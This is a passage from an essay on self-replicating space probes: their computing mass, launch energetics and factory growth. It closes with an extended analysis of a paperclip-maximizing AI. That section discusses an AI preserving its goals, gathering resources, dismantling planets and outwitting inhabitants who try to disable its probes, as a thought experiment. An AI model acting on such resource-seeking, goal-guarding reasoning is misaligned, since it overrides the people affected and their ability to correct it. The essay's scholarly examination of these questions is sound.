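The same reasoning applies to a probe. Suppose a simple probe uses one method that works at 90% of sites. A more intelligent probe weighs 5% more but can choose a method that works at any site. For the weight of 100 simple probes, the sender can launch 95 intelligent ones, which would settle 95 sites instead of 90. If the single method worked at 98% of sites, the simple probes would do better. So the sender can do the thinking at home and send a method or a stored plan if it can predict the conditions. Otherwise, the probe has to do more of the thinking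 itself.

One objection to Godfrey-Smith's view draws on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who argued that organisms partly make their own environments instead of just responding to them. A cell keeps the salt and acidity inside its membrane fairly steady, so its enzymes don't have to cope with whatever is outside. A more complex environment therefore doesn't always require more cognition, because an organism can sometimes shut the complexity out. The sender could design a probe to do the same. This objection doesn't refute Godfrey-Smith's thesis, which is about what cognition is for and allows that there may be other ways to do the same job.

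NASA's lunar factory would make its surroundings predictable by paving its floor and setting up radio beacons. A probe that used microbes could do the same with a sealed tank of clean water at a steady temperature, where the microbes would need only chemistry. But the probe can bring only a small tank. To make a bigger one, it has to find metal or glass in rock that nobody has analysed, and the microbes can't help until the probe has crushed that rock and put it in the first tank.

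## Would the necessary computing fit in the small probes assumed for intergalactic expansion?

The replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg would send to other galaxies weighs 30 grams, a little more than an AA battery. That mass includes both its tools and its computer, which has to control every step that chemistry can't do alone, from choosing an asteroid to building the next launcher.

### Thirty grams or 500 tonnes

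Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that people can automate any task they can perform. The AI they expect could also consist of programmed living cells or modified animal brains.

Armstrong and Sandberg judged from natural replicators such as acorns, rather than from a parts list, that 30 grams, "including the AI and the manipulator arms", was not unreasonable. Their upper bound, taken from REPRO, is 500 tonnes, about 17 million times as much.

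The assumption about nature supports a light replicator better than a light AI. The human brain, the only natural example of human-level intelligence, weighs about 1.4 kg, more than 45 times as much as the whole replicator. The assumption about automation implies that a machine could do each job, but not that it would be small. Armstrong and Sandberg mention one self-copying system that could certainly exist, a spaceship carrying human couples, life support, large databases and a factory. They expect it to weigh thousands of tonnes, more than their upper bound. A much lighter machine may well be possible, but they assume full automation rather than deriving it from an analysis of the work.

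On arrival, each replicator would have to build an industry that can take planets apart, surround a star with solar collectors and launch probes at the galaxy's other stars. This industry would be far larger than REPRO's factory. Because probes would go straight from home to every galaxy, two or three generations would be enough to reach nearly every star, so copying errors would have little time to build up.

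### From six hours to eleven thousand years

Electromagnetic launchers at home, powered by collectors around the Sun, would bring the probes up to speed. The probe carries a rocket only for braking. If its exhaust speed is w and it has to shed a speed v, both as fractions of the speed of light, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

e^(artanh(v) / w).

For a fusion rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg use an effective exhaust velocity of w = 0.0843 times the speed of light. Braking from 80% of the speed of light then requires the probe's mass before braking to be e^13.0, or about 450,000, times its mass afterward, so each extra gram of computer adds about 450 kg to the probe. They round the masses up in the final designs.

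| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Probe mass with 30 g replicator | Launch time with 30 g | Launch time with 500 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 35 tonnes | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 15 tonnes | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 5 kg | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.13 billion | 1 kg | 24 minutes | 754 years |

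The launch times assume that the launchers get all of the collectors' power. The last row relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probe, which works best for the most distant galaxies. At the two lower speeds, the sender launches two probes at each galaxy. At 99% of the speed of light, a tiny dust grain can destroy a probe, so the sender launches 40 at each galaxy, or 165 billion in all.

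Launch time is proportional to the replicator's mass, and the six hours in the paper's title applies to a 30-gram replicator. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is still less than a millionth of the age of the universe. A patient sender could therefore send a computer of many tonnes, so the case for intergalactic expansion doesn't depend on fitting an AI into 30 grams.

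Weight matters more if the rockets are worse than expected. In Muehlhauser's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg said that with a 500-tonne replicator and a fusion reactor 45% less efficient, the launch would take a billion years. The expansion of space would put many of the target galaxies out of reach in that time. With the 30-gram replicator, a similar loss of efficiency might only lengthen the launch from six hours to 15 years. He suggested that critics of the plan should look for limits on rocket efficiency or on how small the payload can be.

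A probe's weight also matters in a race to expand. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, found that if two groups from the same species compete openly for the universe, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. He also found that it is effective to expand nearby at a lower speed first, to gather resources for faster and longer flights. A sender with collectors around 1,000 stars could launch the 500-tonne fusion version in about 11 years.

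Light replicators have another advantage: a sender could launch 17 million of them with the energy needed for one heavy replicator. Even if the heavy one always worked, the light ones would establish more sites as long as more than one in 17 million succeeded. The extra attempts don't help much if they all fail for the same reason, such as a controller that can't refine common asteroid rock.

### Storing a mind is easier than running one

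Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how much data the replicator can carry. The densest store they consider is a diamond made of carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms, which stand for 0 and 1. It would hold 5 × 10^22 bits per gram, about 55 times as much as DNA. They estimate that recording the connections in a human brain would take about 100 terabytes. One gram of diamond could then hold a copy of every brain in Britain as well as all the world's data, as estimated around 2011.

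The diamond is only a physical possibility, but DNA storage exists. By 2012, researchers had stored 5.27 million bits, less than a megabyte, in DNA at a density of 6 × 10^20 bits per gram. At that density, a brain's 100 terabytes would fit in about a microgram of DNA.

Storage density alone doesn't show whether the replicator can run the AI, because a working computer also needs processors, electricity and a way to get rid of heat. Armstrong and Sandberg give no figures for these, and they consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design.

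In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016), Andreas Hein estimated that a probe's AI would need a 40-tonne computer. He assumed that the AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain, which he took to be 10^20 calculations a second, and that computers in 2050 would provide 100,000 times as much computing power per kilogram as an existing supercomputer.

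The computer's power supply and cooling weigh more than the computer. Hein estimated that the job might take anywhere from 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts, and designed the probe for 100 megawatts. At one kilowatt per kilogram, it needs 100 tonnes of solar cells. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which a spacecraft can shed only by radiating it away, and this takes another 100 tonnes of radiators. With 20 tonnes for everything else, the total is 260 tonnes. (The table prints "260,000" in a column of tonnes, evidently meaning kilograms.)

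Hein expected the total mass to fall from hundreds of tonnes around 2050 to dozens around 2060, and the Initiative for Interstellar Studies' *von Neumann AI Probe* still gives that estimate. Such a drop would require lighter cells and radiators as well as a lighter computer. Either the computer would have to use much less power, or the cells and radiators would have to handle more power per kilogram.

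Özkural (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Simulation Probes for Interstellar Expeditions*, was far more optimistic. He extrapolated Moore's law, the trend towards ever more transistors on a chip, and expected a laptop to be able to simulate a human brain in real time around 2025. As of 2026, no laptop does this, partly because nobody has a complete map of a human brain.

Much of the disagreement is about how much computing a brain does. Other estimates are far below Hein's, some near 10^15 operations a second. For scale, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which many data centres installed in 2025, performs roughly 2 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts. The rough comparison below combines these figures with Hein's figures for solar cells and radiators.

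| Computer | Operations per second | Power | Mass with solar cells and radiators |
|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate for a brain, with computers expected in 2050 | 10^20 | 100 megawatts | 260 tonnes |
| High estimate, with racks from 2025 | 10^20 | 60 megawatts | 820 tonnes |
| Low estimate for a brain, with racks from 2025 | 10^15 | 600 watts | 8 kg |
| 30 grams, split equally between chip, cells and radiators | 1.7 × 10^13 | 10 watts | 30 g |

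The last row is generous, since it leaves nothing for the arms, drill or casing. It also assumes about as much sunlight as Earth gets. Sunlight in our asteroid belt is about one-seventh as strong, so the cells would supply less than 2 watts there. Hein would put the computer close to the star for this reason, but the replicator has to go where it can mine ore.

A controller running on 10 watts could do plenty of feedback control and some planning. But the low estimate of a brain's computing power is 60 times what the controller would have, and the high estimate is about 6 million times.

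A probe may not need as much computing as a brain. The largest openly available language models of 2025 can write programs and plan tasks with many steps, and they fit on a single server with eight Blackwell chips. The server weighs about 140 kg and draws up to 14 kilowatts. Adding cells to power it and radiators to cool it would bring the total to about 170 kg. It is unclear whether such a model could run a mine, but the weight of the hardware wouldn't rule it out. In the fusion version, launching 170 kg to every galaxy would take about four years.

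### How much better could chips get?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts (Hein uses 25), so human-level intelligence doesn't require megawatts. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^20 operations a second, it does about 3 million times as many per joule as the 2025 racks. Hein cites Koomey's law, a trend in which computing per joule doubles every 1.57 years. At that pace, chips would match the brain's efficiency in about 34 years, but progress has been slower since about 2000.

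Thermodynamics sets a limit for ordinary chips. Erasing one bit releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Hein lists a value 100 times lower, which would apply at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space.

If the 30-gram replicator had to do 10^20 operations a second on 10 watts, it could use 10^-19 joules for each, enough to erase about 35 bits at room temperature. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has hundreds of logic gates, and most of them erase information as they work. So even a perfect conventional chip couldn't reach that rate on 10 watts at room temperature.

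Running the chip colder doesn't help a small probe. At 30 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is a tenth of what it is at room temperature, but each square metre of radiator gives off 10,000 times less heat, so the radiator would have to be about 1,000 times larger. Circuits that avoid erasing bits could in theory use less than this minimum, but nobody has built a useful computer that way.

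This isn't a strong argument against a human-level mind in a small probe. If the 10^20 figure is right, the brain uses almost as little energy per operation. This suggests that the figure describes the operations needed to simulate a brain on a computer, and that thinking itself might take far fewer. A mind running at 10^15 operations a second would be far from the limit. A 30-gram AI running at that speed would need chips about 60 times more efficient than those of 2025, and even lighter cells and radiators if it also had to carry tools.

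### Building the larger computer after landing

The sender can avoid the problem by sending the AI as stored data. Hein's probe keeps its AI switched off in flight, since there is no sunlight to power it. A small replicator could also leave the large computer behind and, as in Tegmark's scenario, build one from local material on arrival. A weak controller would run the first machines until the new computer is ready for the AI.

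| Step | What the weak controller has to do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive | Choose a star with asteroids or planets, brake and land | 2 and 3 |
| Get power | Unfold the solar cells and keep them facing the star | 1 and 2 |
| Grow | Dig, refine, and make more tools | 2 and 3 |
| Make chips | Get a chip process working with local materials | 3 |
| Load the AI | Read the store, fill the new computer's memory and compare checksums | 1 |
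| Hand over | Run stored test problems and compare the answers | 1 |

Loading the AI is easy, since reading 100 terabytes at a billion bits a second takes about nine days. The earlier steps are harder, and making chips is among the hardest jobs in the factory. If none of the stored chip processes works with the local materials, the controller has to invent one, a level 4 task, before the AI that might have invented it can run. Building a larger computer on arrival therefore reduces the intelligence the controller needs for work after the handover, such as redesigning the probe or taking a planet apart, but not for the first mine or the first chip.

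To copy itself, a true replicator must be able to make its own controller, so it can build a larger computer by making many controllers and linking them. By the rough figures above, 12,000 copies of the 30-gram replicator, weighing 360 kg in total, could do as much computing as one rack from 2025. That would take about 14 doublings. After about 23 doublings, 6 million copies weighing 180 tonnes could reach 10^20 operations a second. The weak controller only has to manage those doublings, which may be mostly repetition once the first copy works.

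The controller might also run the stored AI very slowly, if it had enough working memory. A controller 6 million times too slow would take about ten weeks to run each second of the AI's thinking, and about 670 years to run an hour. That might be fast enough for choosing between two moons, but it would be far too slow for dealing with a failing furnace.

In Muehlhauser's interview, Sandberg listed the AI needs of space mining and engineering among the questions that still needed work. He thought that "lower order intelligence might be adequate", because many animals build elaborate structures and navigate complex surroundings without much general intelligence. The comparison with animals makes it more plausible that a weak controller could dig and assemble, but it is less helpful for chipmaking, since only humans refine metal or silicon. Sandberg gave the question of AI needs one star out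 of three for priority, and gave three to the distribution of large dust particles in space.

A heavier controller is probably the better answer if the sender doubts that 10 watts of computing is enough. A few years of extra launch time would allow for a server that could run a much more capable program from the first day. It would also need spares, since Hein expects parts of the computer to fail regularly and wants robots to replace them from a depot. Even if the server and its spares weighed several hundred kilograms, they would be a small part of the 500-tonne upper bound.

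### Taking Mercury apart

The launch times assume that the collectors around the Sun already exist. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building them from Mercury's material in 31 years, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The replicators would have to do something similar at their destinations, so the schedule also indicates how much work the plan leaves to automatic machines.

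Growth comes from a feedback loop in which solar collectors power the launch of material for more collectors. One square kilometre of panels near the Sun delivers about 3 gigawatts after losses. A tenth of this goes into launching material off Mercury, which takes about 9 million joules per kilogram, so the launchers can lift about 34 kg a second, or some 5 million tonnes in five years. If half of that becomes collectors, at 3.9 kg per square metre, it adds about 680 square kilometres. Processing the material takes another five years, after which the new collectors start supplying power. About six rounds are enough to surround the Sun, and most of Mercury is dismantled in the last four years.

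This calculation is about energy, and it assumes that the number of diggers, refineries and launchers grows as fast as the power supply. The machines would have to build more machines quickly enough to double their total about every six months. At the 52-year doubling time of REPRO's factory, the same growth would take about 2,900 years, which is still short by cosmic standards.

Waste heat is a more serious objection to the schedule. The blogger thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if all the Sun's power went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000 K. If the launchers produce as much heat as the energy they use to lift rock, and the machines can withstand 4,000 K, removing the planet takes at least 53 years. At 2,000 K it takes about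 850 years, and at 1,000 K about 13,600. Armstrong and Sandberg use only a tenth of the power for lifting, so there could be up to nine times as much heat, and removal could take up to nine times as long.

The objection rules out the 31-year figure, but probably not the plan. Thequantummilkman also suggests using lighter collectors and mining asteroids, which are spread out and can cool more easily. A solid iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, enclosing the Sun at Mercury's distance, would take about 14% of the asteroid belt's mass, not counting struts and generators. Machines on one planet could share a central computer, but asteroids on opposite sides of a star may be most of an hour apart by radio, so each site would need its own controller for anything urgent.

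Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports an earlier objection from the writer Alex Knapp, who calculated with the astronomer Phil Plait that it would take 174 years to recover the energy spent on dismantling Mercury. That figure corresponds to collectors that gather only about a millionth of the Sun's output. A complete set would recover the energy within days, so the objection applies to an early stage of the project and only weakly to the finished one.

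### If automation has a limit

Models of expansion between galaxies can leave all this machinery out. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, asks how much of the universe something like a self-replicating probe would have filled by now. The model has three parameters: how often a galaxy produces such an expansion by itself, how fast it spreads, and how early the first one could start. Kipping calls the result an "infection", meaning any spreading change that leaves a region without observers like us. The filled share of galaxies is

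f = 1 − e^(−X),

where X is the average number of separate expansions that could have reached a given galaxy by now. X is nearly proportional to the rate and to the cube of the speed. Starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, expansions would have filled half the universe if about one galaxy in a million had produced one. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

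Kipping deliberately leaves the mechanism open because guesses about advanced technology tend to become dated. The model has no parameter for the probe's intelligence or for the time needed to build an industry, and it assumes that new expansions leave each galaxy immediately. This simplification makes little difference, even if the machines are slow. At the density of galaxies Kipping uses, neighbouring galaxies are roughly 15 million light-years apart, a flight of 150 million years at a tenth of the speed of light. If a poorly controlled factory needed a million years to start working in each galaxy, it would delay the spread by less than 1%.

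If no machine could run the factory a probe needs to copy itself, the rate of intergalactic expansion would be zero. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Kipping finds that this rate has to be around 10^-20 per star per billion years to fit our own existence. It could be that low because replicators are too hard to build, or because hardly anyone exists to build them. The empty sky is therefore weak evidence about how much intelligence a replicator needs.

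Other recent work also leaves the computing requirement open. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a civilization can expand only if it survives long enough to develop AI-run industry in space. Beren (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, accepts the earlier arguments that sending the probes is feasible and treats what they do on arrival as a separate question.

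Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that a fundamental limit on what machines can automate might make colonization impossible. They answer that such a limit would have to apply to every technology that any species ever invents. That is a good reply if the limit is supposed to explain why nobody has arrived here, but it doesn't show that no limit exists. The limit could also be milder, allowing full automation but only in a machine of hundreds of tonnes. The launch would then take thousands of years instead of hours, and the rest of the plan could go ahead much as before.

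## Does a goal as simple as making paperclips lower the requirement?

A simple goal can take difficult work, so a sender that wants only paperclips may still need a complex probe, even though a paperclip is much simpler than a starship. "Prove Fermat's last theorem" is a short instruction, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to carry it out.

### The clip and the machine that makes it

Suppose a paperclip is 13 cm of steel wire with three bends. Describing the wire takes three numbers, for its length, thickness and material. Each bend takes three more, for its position, angle and tightness. At 10 bits per number, the 12 numbers take up 120 bits. Each memory store on Freitas's probe holds about 9 × 10^12 bits, roughly 75 billion times as much.

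The probe also needs plans for a machine to make the clips. At the 10,000 bits per kilogram that Freitas assumed for machinery, a 100 kg press adds a million bits to the probe's plans, about one part in nine million. His factory already rolls and extrudes metal and makes threaded bolts, so it can do most of the work. The plans would hardly be longer if the probe had to make bicycles instead.

A goal as simple as making paperclips doesn't lower the requirement, because the probe must still be able to copy itself, and that already takes every ability needed to make paperclips of ordinary size. A different product would raise the requirement only if making it took an ability that copying the probe doesn't. Human colonists would raise it, because they need air, food and an upbringing.

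If the goal sets no minimum size, a paperclip a tenth as long, wide and thick as a full-sized one counts just as much and uses a thousandth of the iron. The maximizer would keep shrinking its clips until it needed finer tools than a chip plant has. A loosely defined goal can therefore be harder to pursue than a precise one, even if it takes fewer bits to write down.

### Any goal with any intelligence

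In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent an agent is puts hardly any limit on what its final goal can be. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

The thesis doesn't cover how much skill a particular goal takes. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motives, because they would take too much memory. A simple goal would need less memory, but a probe that just follows its plans doesn't have to hold the goal at all. Bostrom also thinks an AI with a goal like making paperclips would be easier to create than one with human values, but this makes it easier to build the AI that sends the probe, not the probe itself.

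*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values can't be separated so easily, and calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic". What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values. If trained machines are similar, a pure paperclip maximizer may never exist. Long training in mining and repair might also give a probe's controller unwanted values. For example, it might value running a factory for its own sake and keep enlarging the factory when it should be making clips. This risk is a reason to keep the controller simple, because a device as simple as a thermostat doesn't acquire values.

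Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the orthogonality thesis relies on a notion of "instrumental intelligence", while the claim that humans would lose control of a superintelligent AI relies on "general intelligence", so an argument can't combine the two. Whether or not they are right about the danger, the probe seems to need only the instrumental kind. Mining and repair don't require it to judge whether paperclips are worth making, and a probe that could judge this might stop making them.

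### The same tasks for most goals

Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a version of this thesis in which pursuing power is a "default tendency" for agents with most possible final goals, at least if they are instrumentally rational.

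Bostrom gives self-replicating probes as an example of a tool that would serve many different goals. An AI whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi could send them out to gather material for computers. If the same replicator suits nearly every goal, choosing the goal of making paperclips doesn't let the sender use a simpler one.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligence with random desires. Each complete way the world could turn out, W, gets a score D(W) for how much the agent likes it. The agent then chooses the act A with the highest expected score,

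Σ P_A(W) D(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent does A. The scores all have the same expected value, are as likely to fall above it as below it, and are independent of one another. Gallow proves that in a single decision between two acts, such desires are as likely to favour one act as the other. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds to the agent seeking survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. Some tendencies remain, including one to keep its desires and one to choose acts that leave less to chance.

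Gallow's result assumes independence, meaning that how much an agent likes a world with a trillion paperclips doesn't indicate how much it would like the same world with one more. This assumption doesn't hold for a paperclip maximizer, which always prefers the extra clip and can nearly always make more clips with more iron. The result therefore weakens the claim that most AIs would send probes, but not the claim that a paperclip maximizer would.

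Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow reach other goals, but getting there would take too much time. Likewise, more intelligence would nearly always be useful to a probe, but the sender has to consider what adding it would require and whether something else could do the same job. Bostrom agrees that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own.

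### What the goal removes and what it adds

| Job | Effect of wanting only paperclips | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Form and test scientific theories | Removed | 4 |
| Talk to any inhabitants | Removed | 4 |
| Raise colonists | Removed | 3 or 4 |
| Report discoveries home | Removed, though status reports may still help | 1 |
| Make and check clips | Added | 1 or 2 |
| Keep clips and machines in safe orbits | Added | 2 |
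| Schedule work across a whole planetary system | Added | 3 |
| Mine the core of a planet | Added | 3, or 4 without a stored method |

Dropping exploration saves little weight. Freitas set aside 100 tonnes of his 1,000-tonne payload for small exploratory probes. Using that mass for a bigger seed instead would cut only about 15 years from the 500 the factory needs to reach full size. Dropping exploration reduces the intelligence required by more, because science and contact with aliens are both level 4 jobs.

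Inhabitants could still be a problem even if the probe has no message for them. Freitas thought that humans would probably try to destroy or disable an alien probe that used only a tiny part of one moon. A probe that tried to use every planet would give them a much stronger reason, and outwitting an intelligent enemy is an open-ended task. The sender could avoid most such fights by having the probe pass by any star with artificial radio signals. If inhabited systems are rare, this would only slightly reduce the number of paperclips made.

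Iron is easy to find compared with the rare elements the replicator needs. The asteroid rock that Freitas assumed is about a fifth nickel-iron metal, which a magnet can pull out of crushed ore. In 500 years of digging, mostly for molybdenum, his factory would process ore containing about 12 billion tonnes of this metal. The new probe needs only about 6,000 tonnes of iron, so nearly all the metal would be waste. That waste would be enough for 12 quadrillion clips without further prospecting, though the factory would need many more machines to draw and bend the wire.

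Making as many clips as possible is much harder, and the difficulty comes much more from the quantity than from the product. The four rocky planets contain roughly 4 × 10^24 kg of iron, enough for 4 × 10^27 clips, but most of it is in their cores. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that Mercury's core is richer in iron than its surface and that cooling it during the work could be difficult. The Sun contains about 600 times as much iron as these planets, but none of the probe designs discussed so far includes a way to extract it.

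An AI might keep working even if its goal were a fixed number of paperclips. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to count them again, because each check makes it slightly more certain that there are 32 and its goal gives it no other use for the resources.

The clips would also have to be stored in many separate heaps, because in a heap as massive as a planet, gravity would crush the ones in the middle. If clips start to bend at ten times Earth's air pressure and a heap is about as dense as water, the largest safe heap is about 170 km across. The iron from the four planets would then make about 1.6 million heaps, and the machines would have to keep them from colliding. Armstrong and Sandberg don't consider collisions a major difficulty for solar collectors, because reasonable orbit designs exist and each collector can make small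 corrections. A machine needs only feedback to follow a stored orbit in this way.

### Forty-four simple probes

A sender could also make up for a simple probe by launching many of them. If each has one chance in ten of founding a working site, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n probes succeeds is

1 − 0.9^n.

With 44 probes, this comes to 99%.

Sending more ships to make up for less intelligence adds far more mass than improving the program. A better program needn't weigh any more, and even if it needed ten times the working computers in Freitas's seed, the payload would grow by only about 9%, while 43 extra ships would multiply the total mass by 44. Extra ships are more useful against hazards that no program can prevent, or against problems that the sender can't solve at home.

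If only one probe in ten succeeded, Freitas's factories would also have to build probes faster. The nine probes that he thought a factory might launch in its lifetime would found 0.9 new sites on average, so the probes would eventually die out. But if a factory spent another 500 years growing, it could build three probes every two years and finish 44 in about 29 years, instead of 22,000 years at its original size. The extra growth and building would make each thousand-year cycle about 50% longer.

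A paperclip maximizer would usually lose little by waiting. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, and the expansion of the universe puts at most about one of those out of range each year. By staying home for a million years, the maximizer would therefore lose less than 0.03% of them, unless a rival got there first.

Waiting matters more if the sender values later clips less. If each year of delay makes a clip worth 1% less to it, a delay of 530 years cuts the value to about a 200th. Bostrom points out that such a sender would discount the resources used for later probes in the same way, so it wouldn't necessarily stop expanding.

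As with repeated attempts at digging, the 99% figure holds only if the probes fail independently. Armstrong and Sandberg's 40 probes per galaxy protect against losses from dust, but not against a flaw that all 40 share. In each row below, a single probe sent to a random star has a one in ten chance of succeeding.

| Why nine probes in ten fail | 1 probe | 10 probes | 44 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
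| Separate accidents | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| The design can't work at half the stars, and has a 20% chance at the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| The design can't work at nine stars in ten, and always works at the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, even a million probes wouldn't raise the chance above 50%. Using different designs would help more than sending more copies. Suppose the sender has four designs, each of which could work at half the stars, independently of the others. Sending 11 probes of each design, for the same total of 44, raises the chance of success from 50% to about 91%. The sender does the extra thinking at home, but a site that copies all four designs must be able to build all four.

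Designs from the same sender may still share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about asteroid rock. To correct it, someone has to find out why the probes are failing.

### A few designers and many builders

A few sites with powerful computers could invent new methods for all the others, which would only need to send reports and follow the instructions that come back. Near the Sun, there are about four stars in every 1,000 cubic light-years, so a central site serving every star within 10 light-years would cover about 17 stars, and the longest wait for an answer would be 20 years. If it served every star within 100 light-years, it would cover about 17,000, but the wait could reach 200 years.

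In the second case, fewer than one site in 10,000 would need to work at level 4. The rest would still have to keep their machines running and diagnose urgent faults themselves, and the first probe to reach a new region might have no design site close enough to be useful.

A single mistake at a design site could affect thousands of stars. For instance, the site might send out instructions for a new seal that crumbles after 30 years. It could test the seal at ten sites first, but this might add two centuries or more to the delay.

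The sender may also want few minds so that it can keep control. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, because it is then more likely to achieve them. He adds that an AI unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten that stability. If there were a mind at each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars, any one of them could start to want something other than paperclips. A simple factory can break down, but it can't choose a different goal. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that the small number of probe generations in their plan would also make central control easier.

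The machines could stop some of their thinking once they finish building. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Once the machines have used all the iron they can reach in a star system, they can stop prospecting, mining and making chips. The clips won't rust in a vacuum, so they need hardly any repair. The machines could also turn most of one another into clips, although the last few would have to remain.

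If the sender wants the paperclips to last, guarding them could go on indefinitely. Small course corrections based on stored orbits would prevent most collisions, but defending against rivals would take more than that. If the nearest design site is 100 light-years away, an attack could be over long before advice from it arrives.

### Minds at every star, or at few?

The best argument for putting a powerful mind at every star is that it would use almost none of the material available for paperclips. A 260-tonne computer, the size Hein estimated for a human-level AI, uses material that could have made at most 260 million clips. In a star system with as much iron as our four rocky planets, the computer would make up for those lost clips if it raised the yield by one part in 10^19. A clever controller could easily do that by losing a little less metal in refining or finding one more small asteroid.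 Failures also matter more to a maximizer than to a sender that only wants to spread, because each failed site means fewer clips.

But this argument is about a computer that the factory builds after it has started working. It shows that a mind at every star is probably worth having, not that the probe needs one to get started. A simple probe that fails also leaves the iron in place, so the sender can find out what went wrong and send a better design 10,000 years later, as long as nobody else has taken the system.

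The argument that a few minds are enough depends on how similar the star systems are. If most have asteroids that suit the same few methods, nearly every factory repeats what others have done, and a handful of design sites can deal with the exceptions. If every system poses different chemical problems, each factory may get stuck several times before it can build a new probe. If each answer takes a century, five such problems would add 500 years to a replication cycle. That delay is bearable if the factory can shut down safely while it waits, but not if a problem destroys the factory before the answer arrives.

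The sender could also do the work in two stages. Simple probes would spread first, using only asteroids and comets. Factories proven to make good computers would then load a more capable AI and start on the planets, whose iron would still be there even after a million years.
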